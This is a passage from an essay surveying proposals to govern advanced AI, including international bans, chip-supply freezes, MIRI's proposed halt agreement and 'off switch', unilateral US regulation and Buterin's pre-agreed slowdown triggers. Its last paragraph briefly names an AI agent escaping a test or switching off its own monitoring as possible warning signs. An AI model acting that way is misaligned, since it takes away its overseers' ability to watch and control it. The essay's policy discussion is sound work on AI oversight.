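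*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a related problem. Radar can show that a country has launched missiles, but experts would have to judge whether a piece of AI research was dangerous, and they often disagree. The plan has no procedure for settling such disputes. In one episode of the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. One of the plan's authors accepted that a better procedure might be possible, but thought that even this loose arrangement would be safer than no arrangement.

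Davidson would instead start by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add computing power later, but they would find it very hard to destroy existing factories. The disadvantage is that developers might then rely on smaller systems whose reasoning people cannot read. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but his argument for keeping options open seems to support starting with the chip freeze.

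Leaders' errors would still matter under an international deal. An essay by Algorism, a little-known project, observes that in the failures the deal's proposers imagine, the monitoring works but people misuse the results. In these scenarios, regulators defer to companies, officials approve unsafe systems because they want to succeed, and one leader races ahead and dares the others to stop him. The essay recommends that leaders commit themselves to standards such as truthfulness. Independent inspectors and protected whistleblowers would probably be more reliable, since the leaders most likely to ignore a warning are also likely to break such a commitment.

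### Preparing to stop

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, think Plan A would let AI become too capable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict dangerous research and limit how much computing anyone may use to train a system. People could still use today's safe systems. The institute's president, Nate Soares, doubts that people working with AI systems on alignment would reach the right answers, but thinks attempting Plan A might at least convince governments to stop.

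A halt would address both errors and residual risk, because nobody, careful or careless, could build the dangerous system. Leaders would have to keep forgoing the large gains from building it, perhaps for decades. Plan A expects such an agreement to break down sooner than that. The history of arms control offers some support for this view, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026.

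Governments could prepare to halt dangerous AI development without deciding whether they ever will. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from the institute, uses the term "off switch" for the technology, laws and institutions that governments would need to do this together. They could begin by tracking chips and planning for emergencies. This would be useful even to a government that expects AI to go well, because that expectation could be wrong. A government could still misuse the power to shut systems down, so the off switch would need safeguards.

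Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow them too. If he is right, an American president has less reason to wait for a treaty. But the United States would lose part of its lead if he is wrong, and might have less time for safety work later.

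The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who is unsure how soon superintelligence will arrive, suggests that people agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or an exceptionally severe pandemic. People who think the danger is exaggerated could accept this because they expect these events never to happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would keep such a promise, since people have ignored many earlier warning signs. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause is a reason to share his doubt. Several of Buterin's events would also be disasters, so governments would need earlier triggers, such as an AI agent escaping from a test or switching off its own monitoring.
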